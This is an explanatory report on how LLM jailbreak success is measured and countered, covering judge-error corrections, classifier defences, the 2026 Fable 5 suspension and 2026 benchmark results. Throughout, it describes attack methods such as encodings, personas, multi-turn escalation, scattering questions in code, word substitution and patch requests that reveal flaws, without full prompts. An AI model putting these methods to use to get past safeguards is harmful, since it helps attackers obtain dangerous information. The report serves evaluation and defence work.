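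Better judges now exist. Mu tested six on two sets of human-labelled answers, five of them with the same underlying model so that only the method differed. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and marks the answer to each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES and the first set came from the same team, which may have helped JADES on that set but not on the second.

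Even a poor judge can produce a roughly correct total. In the second set, 73 of the 330 answers were real successes. Based on its published scores, JailbreakBench's judge flagged about 85 answers as successes, of which 30 were failures, and missed 18 real successes. Its overall success rate would be 26%, close to the true 22%, although more than a third of the successes it reported were wrong.

### How to discount an older success rate

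Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes. Let a be the true success rate per answer, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. On average, the judge will report

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a).

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

A hypothetical 2023 paper reports success on 80% of requests within ten tries each. Its judge correctly passes 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures. If the tries are independent and every request is equally hard, the judge passed about 14.9% of individual answers, since 1 − (1 − 0.149)^10 ≈ 0.80. The true success rate per answer is then (0.149 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 6.1%.

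Suppose the model normally gets 90% of comparable questions right and the jailbreak reduces that accuracy by one third, about the average tax for Haiku 4.5. Only 60% of the model's harmful answers will then be correct.

| | Per try | Within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| As the paper reports it | 14.9% | 80% |
| Without the judge's mistakes | 6.1% | 47% |
| Correct answers only | 3.6% | 31% |

The reported success rate of 80% falls to 31%, and the attacker would still have to work out which answers were correct. If the judge had wrongly passed 15% of failures instead of 10%, the paper could have reported 80% even if no attack had succeeded.

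Correcting for a judge's errors can also raise the success rate. Judges like those of Timm and colleagues seldom count a failed attempt as a success but miss almost a quarter of real jailbreaks, so they would give a success rate of 50% when the true rate was about 64%.

The right values of t and f are hard to find because a judge's error rates depend on the answers it is grading. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on two models with the same true success rate of 50%, but measures 60% for one and 46% for the other. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compared their judge with human labels and found that it flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. Under the formula, a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of answers. In the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of the answers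 to jailbreak prompts, so the formula would give a negative success rate. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been much lower there, perhaps because the human-labelled answers were harder to judge.

When a paper doesn't report its judge's errors, a reader with access to the model's answers can check a sample of the ones counted as successes. If only 20 out of 50 are real successes, a one-try success rate of 80% becomes about 32%, plus any successes the judge missed.

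No such formula corrects for the age of the model, so even a corrected rate describes only the model in the original test. Maple and colleagues say that published rates differ from those in new tests partly because the original models may have been easier to jailbreak, and partly because a jailbreak tuned on one model may not transfer to others.

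## How developers block known jailbreaks, 2023 to 2026

Old success rates go out of date partly because developers react to published jailbreaks. Retraining the model or adding a classifier usually stops the reported prompt, but it is harder to stop related prompts without also blocking many harmless requests.

### Changing the model

The simplest fix is to add the jailbreak to the refusal training. Suppose a chatbot that should refuse to discuss cake gives recipes to anyone who claims to be writing a film. The developer can collect a few hundred such requests, pair each with a refusal and train the model on them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used this method to remove a model's weakness to requests phrased in the past tense, though the model also refused more harmless questions. This training tends to work on new requests that use the same template, but it may do nothing against a different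 kind of attack. Claude v1.3, for example, resisted the AIM template but not requests encoded in Base64.

In 2024 OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text from a web page or a tool. If the system prompt forbids a topic and the user claims that the developer has lifted the ban, the model should ignore the claim. Many role-play scripts rely on similar claims, so this training should also help against scripts the developer has never seen. It does little against a forbidden request written in Zulu or in the past tense, because the request claims no special authority and the model still has to recognize the topic. The model may also ignore a legitimate instruction that looks like an attempt to override the rules.

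OpenAI also trained its o-series reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, so that they could recall the relevant rule and work out whether it applied before answering. In principle, this generalises further than training on example refusals, because a rule about cake recipes covers a request in any language or disguise. The extra reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive, and the model can still misapply the rule, as o1-preview did with requests phrased in the past tense.

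### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) doubted that any fixed defence would last, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best new ones within hours of release. The researchers proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each family after seeing a handful of examples.

One method starts with a single successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the strategy behind it, then writes prompts in the same style for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. The developer uses these prompts, along with ordinary conversations, to retrain a filter that screens requests before they reach the main model.

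The researchers gave the retrained filter examples of six strategies, then tested it on the same variants and on altered ones to see how far it generalised.

| Strategy | Variant the filter had seen | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |
| ReNeLLM, which hides the request in another task | Completing a table or a program | Completing a paragraph |
| Crescendo, which escalates over several messages | Plain text | Base64 or leetspeak |
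| Skeleton Key, which asks for a warning in place of a refusal | The basic request | The same, with a demanded opening phrase |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | A certain number of examples | More examples |
| PAIR | Ordinary rewording | Rewording with translated and misspelled words |

The filter was Llama Guard 2, a small open-weight model, and it protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn. After it was retrained on one example of each strategy and the prompts generated from that example, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% for the seen variants and 93.6% for the unseen ones.

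Most of the benefit depended on generating more examples. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets. With 1,000 generated prompts per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. They also tested text-matching rules written by a language model. These cut the success rate on seen variants more than 15-fold but lost much more of their effect on unseen ones, as one would expect of a defence based on wording.

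The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. This result somewhat overstates the filter's performance, because the harmless conversations used in training and testing came from the same collection, and the researchers suspect it partly adapted to that collection.

The unseen variants also closely resembled the seen ones. Blocking Morse code after seeing a Caesar cipher is generalisation, but the experiment didn't test a strategy that was missing from the training examples. The approach also assumes that the developer can spot jailbroken answers after sending them, and that the first few do little damage. Peng and colleagues say the approach may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm.

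### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tried to prepare its classifiers for jailbreaks in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules in their chemical weapons example allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with purifying restricted chemicals.

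A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in known jailbreak styles, sometimes combining several changes. A language model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Because the same content appears in many forms, the classifiers should learn to recognise the subject regardless of form. Examples of permitted content help keep the classifiers from blocking every mention of a chemical.

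One classifier screens the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This check helps against jailbreaks that disguise only the request, because the answer is still in ordinary language. Developers also train the input classifier to block requests that try to set up a code for the answer, which would hide it from the output classifier.

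Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

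Nine reports got answers to more than six questions at that level, so they would count as universal jailbreaks if a majority were enough. Sharma and colleagues think the best reports mainly exploited the grading, by asking vaguer and more innocent questions or by getting very long answers that happened to meet the marking criteria. When they required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report got more than five.

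But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which ruled it out as a product. The researchers then built a version that needed less compute, with a different constitution covering chemical weapons, and tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques not in its training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of Claude.ai conversations, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

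The attackers in the bounty programme never targeted this version, so its 95% result applies only to static attacks. An earlier version had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, but it refused 44% of traffic.

The researchers also compared defences on a sample of the prompts from the bounty programme. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, partly because attackers had changed the questions to get them past the defences. For this kind of attack, almost all of the protection came from the classifiers. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

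### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed two gaps in the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a question through a computer program and ask the model to put them together and answer. An attacker could also tell the model to replace revealing words in its answer with innocent ones, as if a cake recipe said "snow" for flour and "gold" for butter. A classifier that saw only the answer couldn't decode the substitutes. These attacks also made the model's answers worse. On graduate-level science questions, one attack that scattered the question reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%.

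Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a classifier read the answer together with the request. This "exchange classifier" was harder to evade but used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they screened every exchange with a detector that needs little compute and sent only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, the cheap detector is a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal activity as it writes. If x is the list of numbers describing that activity, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

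σ(w · x + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model has already computed x, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, both taken before σ is applied. The two make somewhat different mistakes, so together they miss less than either does alone.

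| System | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is impressive, but there is less evidence that the final version is more robust. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the two-stage system's rate, they would be expected to find about 1.7 in the same number of attempts, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the older design's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they weren't, and the tests also used different models, questions and bounties. No attack on the final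 version got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the improvement because the 0.38% came from classifiers with a different constitution. In the newer tests, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Adaptive attacks on classifiers exist, and experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system using automated tools and considerable effort.

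### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led the US government to force a widely used model offline. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive security work. The dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

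| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raises concerns with senior US officials |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
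| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic shut out all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately.

*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the technique, drawing on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's findings. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws, using no cipher, persona or other disguise. It refused to do a security review but wrote patches when they asked it to fix the code, and they turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the patches to learn where the flaws were. Like questions about history, the technique exploits ambiguous intent.

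### Was it a serious jailbreak?

The government treated it as a national security matter. According to Nolan, the White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials described the export controls as a last resort. One official said that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. The press also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear.

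Anthropic called the technique narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, said that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company's later account added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities.

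Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reported that the signatories argued the jailbreak only enabled secure code review. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was less forgiving, saying simply that users had got around the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days.

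The government was worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic pointed to what this technique had got out of it. Anthropic has the better evidence on the second point, because there is little to gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 for something that Haiku 4.5 can do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and Moussouris, who read the report at the company's request, appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it. The evidence also doesn't rule out that the same technique could have found harder vulnerabilities in other code.

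### What the patch blocked

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and said that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

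The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique in the report. Anthropic gave no figure for other ways of getting the model to reveal flaws while doing ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledged that the patch also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. This is roughly the trade-off Moussouris had predicted. After the patched model returned, Luta Security argued that self-limiting models are more dangerous than models with no guardrails, because attackers can use another model.

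Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may get through part of this margin without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this kind.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so a programmer with an innocent bug still gets help, though from a less capable model. But Anthropic said that Opus 4.8, among other models, could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the patch may do little to limit what an attacker can learn with this technique, and its main benefit would be to stop people from using the technique to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities.

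Developers can also loosen a safeguard that blocks too much. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier to let through more harmless requests, although the company still considered the model capable of significantly helping someone develop a biological weapon.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

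- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

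That rule would have settled the Fable 5 dispute in Anthropic's favour, provided everyone accepted its tests. A plain request to fix code is about as easy to discover and use as a jailbreak can be, but it rates CJS-0 if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. An official worried mainly about how easily the technique could spread might well want a different formula.

A jailbreak's rating on the scale can also fall without a fix. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have rated high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

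### How long fixes take

Outsiders usually can't calculate how long a fix took, because developers rarely publish both the date they learned of the jailbreak and the date the fix reached users. Software companies often publish both dates for ordinary security flaws.

Even the Fable 5 timeline is incomplete. Access returned, with a patch in place, 19 days after the government's directive, but Kahn reports that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Those 19 days are also a poor measure of how long attackers could use the technique on the public service, because the model was offline for most of them. Fable 5 had been available for about three days before the suspension.

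Other cases from 2024 onwards give only rough limits on how long jailbreaks last. The past-tense attack still worked on o1-preview about two months after publication, and there is no public date for a later fix. Anthropic's 2026 paper describes how new classifiers closed gaps in the old ones, but not how long each gap was open. Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a filter needs, but not how long a company would take to notice a jailbreak, retrain the filter and release it.

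Unless developers say when they blocked a jailbreak, researchers can only compare successive versions of a model, as they did with AIM on GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic has promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, but it has not set a deadline for finishing a fix. It has also promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate attacks.

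## What still works on the models of 2026

Anyone can test whether old kinds of jailbreak work on new models, even when developers don't publish the dates of their fixes. Several teams did so in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Some models resisted every attack in a large test, while an attacker could expect to break another model for less than $100.

### FAR.AI's test of July 2026

Timm and colleagues compared the main models of four companies, using attacks built from 67 components. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. The rest are 21 additions, such as personas and bans on refusing, 17 transformations, such as encodings, and 6 follow-up messages. If a chatbot refuses to discuss cake, for example, a core strategy might ask it to write the missing chapter of a baking manual. The attacker could also claim to be a pastry chef, encode the request in Base64,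 and follow up with a fixed message asking for more detail.

Most of the components are rewritten versions of public jailbreaks, because the researchers assumed that companies had blocked the exact texts. A model tested with copied prompts could look safe when only the famous wordings had stopped working. Testing the assumption would require running the original prompts alongside the new ones.

The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker assembled another 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly. Each attack used at most one transformation, because models often can't read text that has been through several. This limit excluded stacked ciphers, which had worked well on o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

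There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages, treating each model and domain separately:

1. Try the attack on 8 requests, and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 other requests, and keep it if it works on at least 12.
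3. Try it on all 72 requests, and count it as universal if it works on at least 54, or 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Expected cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

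An attack counts here if it was universal in at least one domain. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks.

An expert attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the expert attacks did best on the same models and domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, mostly by leaving out components that don't help.

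### How the cost estimate works

The $58 is what an attacker should expect to spend before finding a first universal jailbreak. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents. The attacker tests every candidate jailbreak on 8 requests, and one in ten does well enough to be tested on 95 more. That averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the expected cost of finding one is $0.10 × 17.5 × 50 = $87.50. Testing every candidate on all 103 requests would raise it to $515. For chemical weapons requests on Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues estimated $102 with the quick first test and $719 without it.

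They also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten variations on one idea are less useful to an attacker than ten different ideas. The estimate assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so it is better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

### Differences between subjects

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any model, which may be partly because of filters outside the models. When the researchers sent requests without a jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro's service blocked at least 97% of those about biology before the model could answer, but none of those about explosives or hacking. Fable 5's service blocked every such request in all five domains.

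A model can also do well without such a filter. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked less than 3% of the plain chemistry requests this way, but the team still found no universal jailbreak for chemistry.

The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 was similarly uneven. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. The company seems to have added protection for biology but left in place the weaknesses that the attacks use, since removing them should have lowered the numbers in every domain.

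### What a result of zero can rule out

None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of the untested combinations may be. If a share p of all combinations were universal, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 independent tries would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

So at the 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out that about three combinations in 1,000 are universal jailbreaks. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could be about 300,000 jailbreaks. If the true share were one in 1,000, a test of this size would miss them all 37% of the time.

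The expert attacks make the result more convincing, because most of them worked on Grok 4.5 and nearly half on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model, so someone who studied Fable 5 for weeks might do better.

The 75% threshold was also stricter in practice, because the automated judges missed 23.6% of real successes. With that error rate, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology the judges missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect attack would tend to score about 67% and fail. Ten attacks did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, so the error rate must vary, but judge errors may explain some of the zeros in biology.

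FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks. In the same month, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. They gradually steered each conversation towards biological weapons, with success rates of up to 88%. This is compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, because FAR.AI fixed its follow-up messages in advance and required an attack to get detailed answers to three quarters of the requests in a domain, which is much harder than getting some information about biological weapons.

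### Old tricks and new ones on Claude

Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence red-teamed Claude models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Earlier sections covered the study's results for tree-of-attacks and persuasion. Franco also tested six fixed methods from h4rm3l, the system that writes attacks as small programs: Base64, simple ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, made-up examples of compliance, a DAN-style role play, and presenting the request as a Wikipedia article.

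| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-attacks | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six h4rm3l methods | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The h4rm3l methods had six attempts at each of 7,826 requests, or 46,956 attempts per model. They succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Even if every success came from a different request, the methods would have worked for only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

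The best-known tricks of 2022 and 2023 have almost stopped working on these models, at least when an attacker uses one at a time. Franco didn't run h4rm3l's search for combinations of tricks, which produced h4rm3l's best attacks in 2024.

Franco attributes most of the remaining weakness to adaptive attacks, which account for most of the successes. But persuasion also did far better than the h4rm3l methods, even though it had only one try per request and no feedback from the target, which makes it a static attack by FAR.AI's definition. Adaptation therefore can't explain that difference. Persuasion seems to do better because it gives the model a reason to answer, while an encoding only hides the request.

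These results are compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. FAR.AI looked for methods that work on most requests in a dangerous domain, while Franco counted individual harmful answers on subjects ranging from insults and copyright to child safety. A method that works on 8.5% of such requests produces hundreds of harmful answers but is far from universal.

### Did Fable 5.1 get worse?

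The two attacks tested on all three models had a combined success rate of 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest. Persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

Part of the change comes from Fable 5.1 replying more often. Fable 5 returned some text on 56.1% of attempts and Fable 5.1 on 76.4%, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Counting only attempts that got a reply, tree-of-attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a fairly small gap. For persuasion the rates were 0.7% and 9.5%, so the higher reply rate doesn't explain that increase.

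Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, but argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rate of both attacks by a similar amount, so the large difference between them points to the target. That isn't certain, because a better writer might well help one-shot persuasion more than tree search. A tree search can recover from a badly written prompt by trying others, while one-shot persuasion depends entirely on the first attempt. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco had not done this.

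The choice of judging rule matters less. Fable 5 had the lowest rate whether Franco required one or all five of the judges to call an answer harmful. When all five had to agree, the rates were 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. A regression from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain.

It also didn't affect every subject. Under tree-of-attacks, the success rate for requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1. The models' worst subjects were different as well:

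- On Opus 4.8, attacks worked on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing or ransomware.
- On Fable 5, they worked on 21.7% of attempts involving misinformation.
- On Fable 5.1, they worked on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation.

A company that chose the model with the lowest overall rate could still end up with the worst one for its own purposes.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

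Three other tests from 2026 seem to give very different pictures of how well known jailbreaks still work.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published papers into working attack programs. The success rates of the 30 attacks it reproduced differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction. This shows that the attacks weren't flukes, although a reproduction that uses a similar judge can also repeat the original judge's mistakes.

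They then ran all 30 against ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The best attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on as many as eight of the ten, but most of the models were old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B. Across all 30 attacks, the success rate averaged 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, so changing only the model made almost a ninefold difference.

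Maple and colleagues reported much lower numbers in the MLCommons benchmark. They sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside 11 known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The 18.65% is an average over all 11 jailbreaks, so it isn't comparable with the 90% that Fang and colleagues reported for their best attacks.

The MLCommons average also combines models that behaved in opposite ways. On the three smaller models, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. These models may not have understood some prompts, or the judge may have been unable to read some disguised answers. The models may also have recognised the jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in November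 2023 when it refused to add 1 and 1 because the request was inside a blocked template.

The choice of requests also affected the result. Maple and colleagues picked requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely without a jailbreak, which raises the starting rate of unsafe answers and leaves less room for a jailbreak to increase it. With jailbreaks, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content.

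*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, ordered by release date. Success rates generally fell with newer models. The paper counted an answer as a success only if it fully met the original request. This is stricter than the MLCommons rule, under which an answer can be unsafe just because it treats the harmful act as acceptable.

The trend is probably real, but the test exaggerates it. If a method needed a model to prepare its attacks, the researchers used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, and then tried the same prompts on all 12 targets. For the newest models, the test partly measures how well attacks prepared on older models transfer, whereas a real attacker could adapt them to the new model. Some of the smaller models also had low rates because they couldn't follow the more complicated prompts.

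The three tests gave mostly consistent results where they overlap. The model gpt-oss-120b did well in both the MLCommons test and the one by Fang and colleagues. In the MLCommons test, jailbreaks raised its share of unsafe answers by only 3.3 percentage points.

The tests also agree reasonably well about which methods still work. In the MLCommons benchmark, role play and templates led to unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request into a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, hardly more than plain requests. Fang and colleagues also found that structured formats, such as code and database queries, did best on average, at 66.0%. The exception is Franco's test, in which a DAN-style script failed almost completely on Claude, so the success of role play on open-weight models is weak evidence that it works on the best-defended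 ones.

An attacker needs only one method that works, so the highest success rate against a model matters more than the average. Half of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* never worked on gpt-oss-120b, but Mousetrap, which disguises the request and gives the model steps for recovering it, succeeded 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 resisted six attacks completely, including tree-of-attacks and the nested fiction of DeepInception, but another method, which never worked on gpt-oss-120b, succeeded 94% of the time.

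### Why a jailbreak may fail on the next version

All four companies in FAR.AI's test have since released newer models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that an old jailbreak may fail on a new model by chance, not only because the developer fixed it.

Pretraining starts from random numbers and presents the text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Post-training has its own seed, which set the order of the examples in a study by Chang and colleagues. They took small models that another team had pretrained on 25 collections of text, with three pretraining seeds for each collection. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different post-training seeds, which made 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Then they sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded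 how often it complied with each prompt.

To compare two models, they calculated the correlation between the two lists of rates. With only 20 answers per prompt, even identical models would not match perfectly, so the researchers corrected for this:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂).

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ describe how consistent each model's rates are between one half of its answers and the other. For example, if r is 0.76 and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 0.95, the corrected value is 0.80.

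| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same text, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A prompt reliably breaks a model if it works at least nine times in ten. Repeating the pretraining with a new seed changed the results much more than switching to different text afterwards did.

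The ranking of templates was even less stable. The prompts included 91 hand-written templates combined with various requests. When two models differed only in their post-training seed, the same template worked best on both 67% of the time. With a new pretraining seed, this fell to 27%.

Some of these changes are between templates that were almost equally good, and each template had only 5 to 24 prompts. But even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points, a new pretraining run on the same text still reversed the order 25.3% of the time. A new post-training seed did so 2.2% of the time.

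Nobody had improved the defences between these models. If a developer had released one of them as the successor to another, users might have concluded that the developer had patched the best jailbreak. A developer that tests only the attacks that worked on its last model could also miss others that have become more effective by chance.

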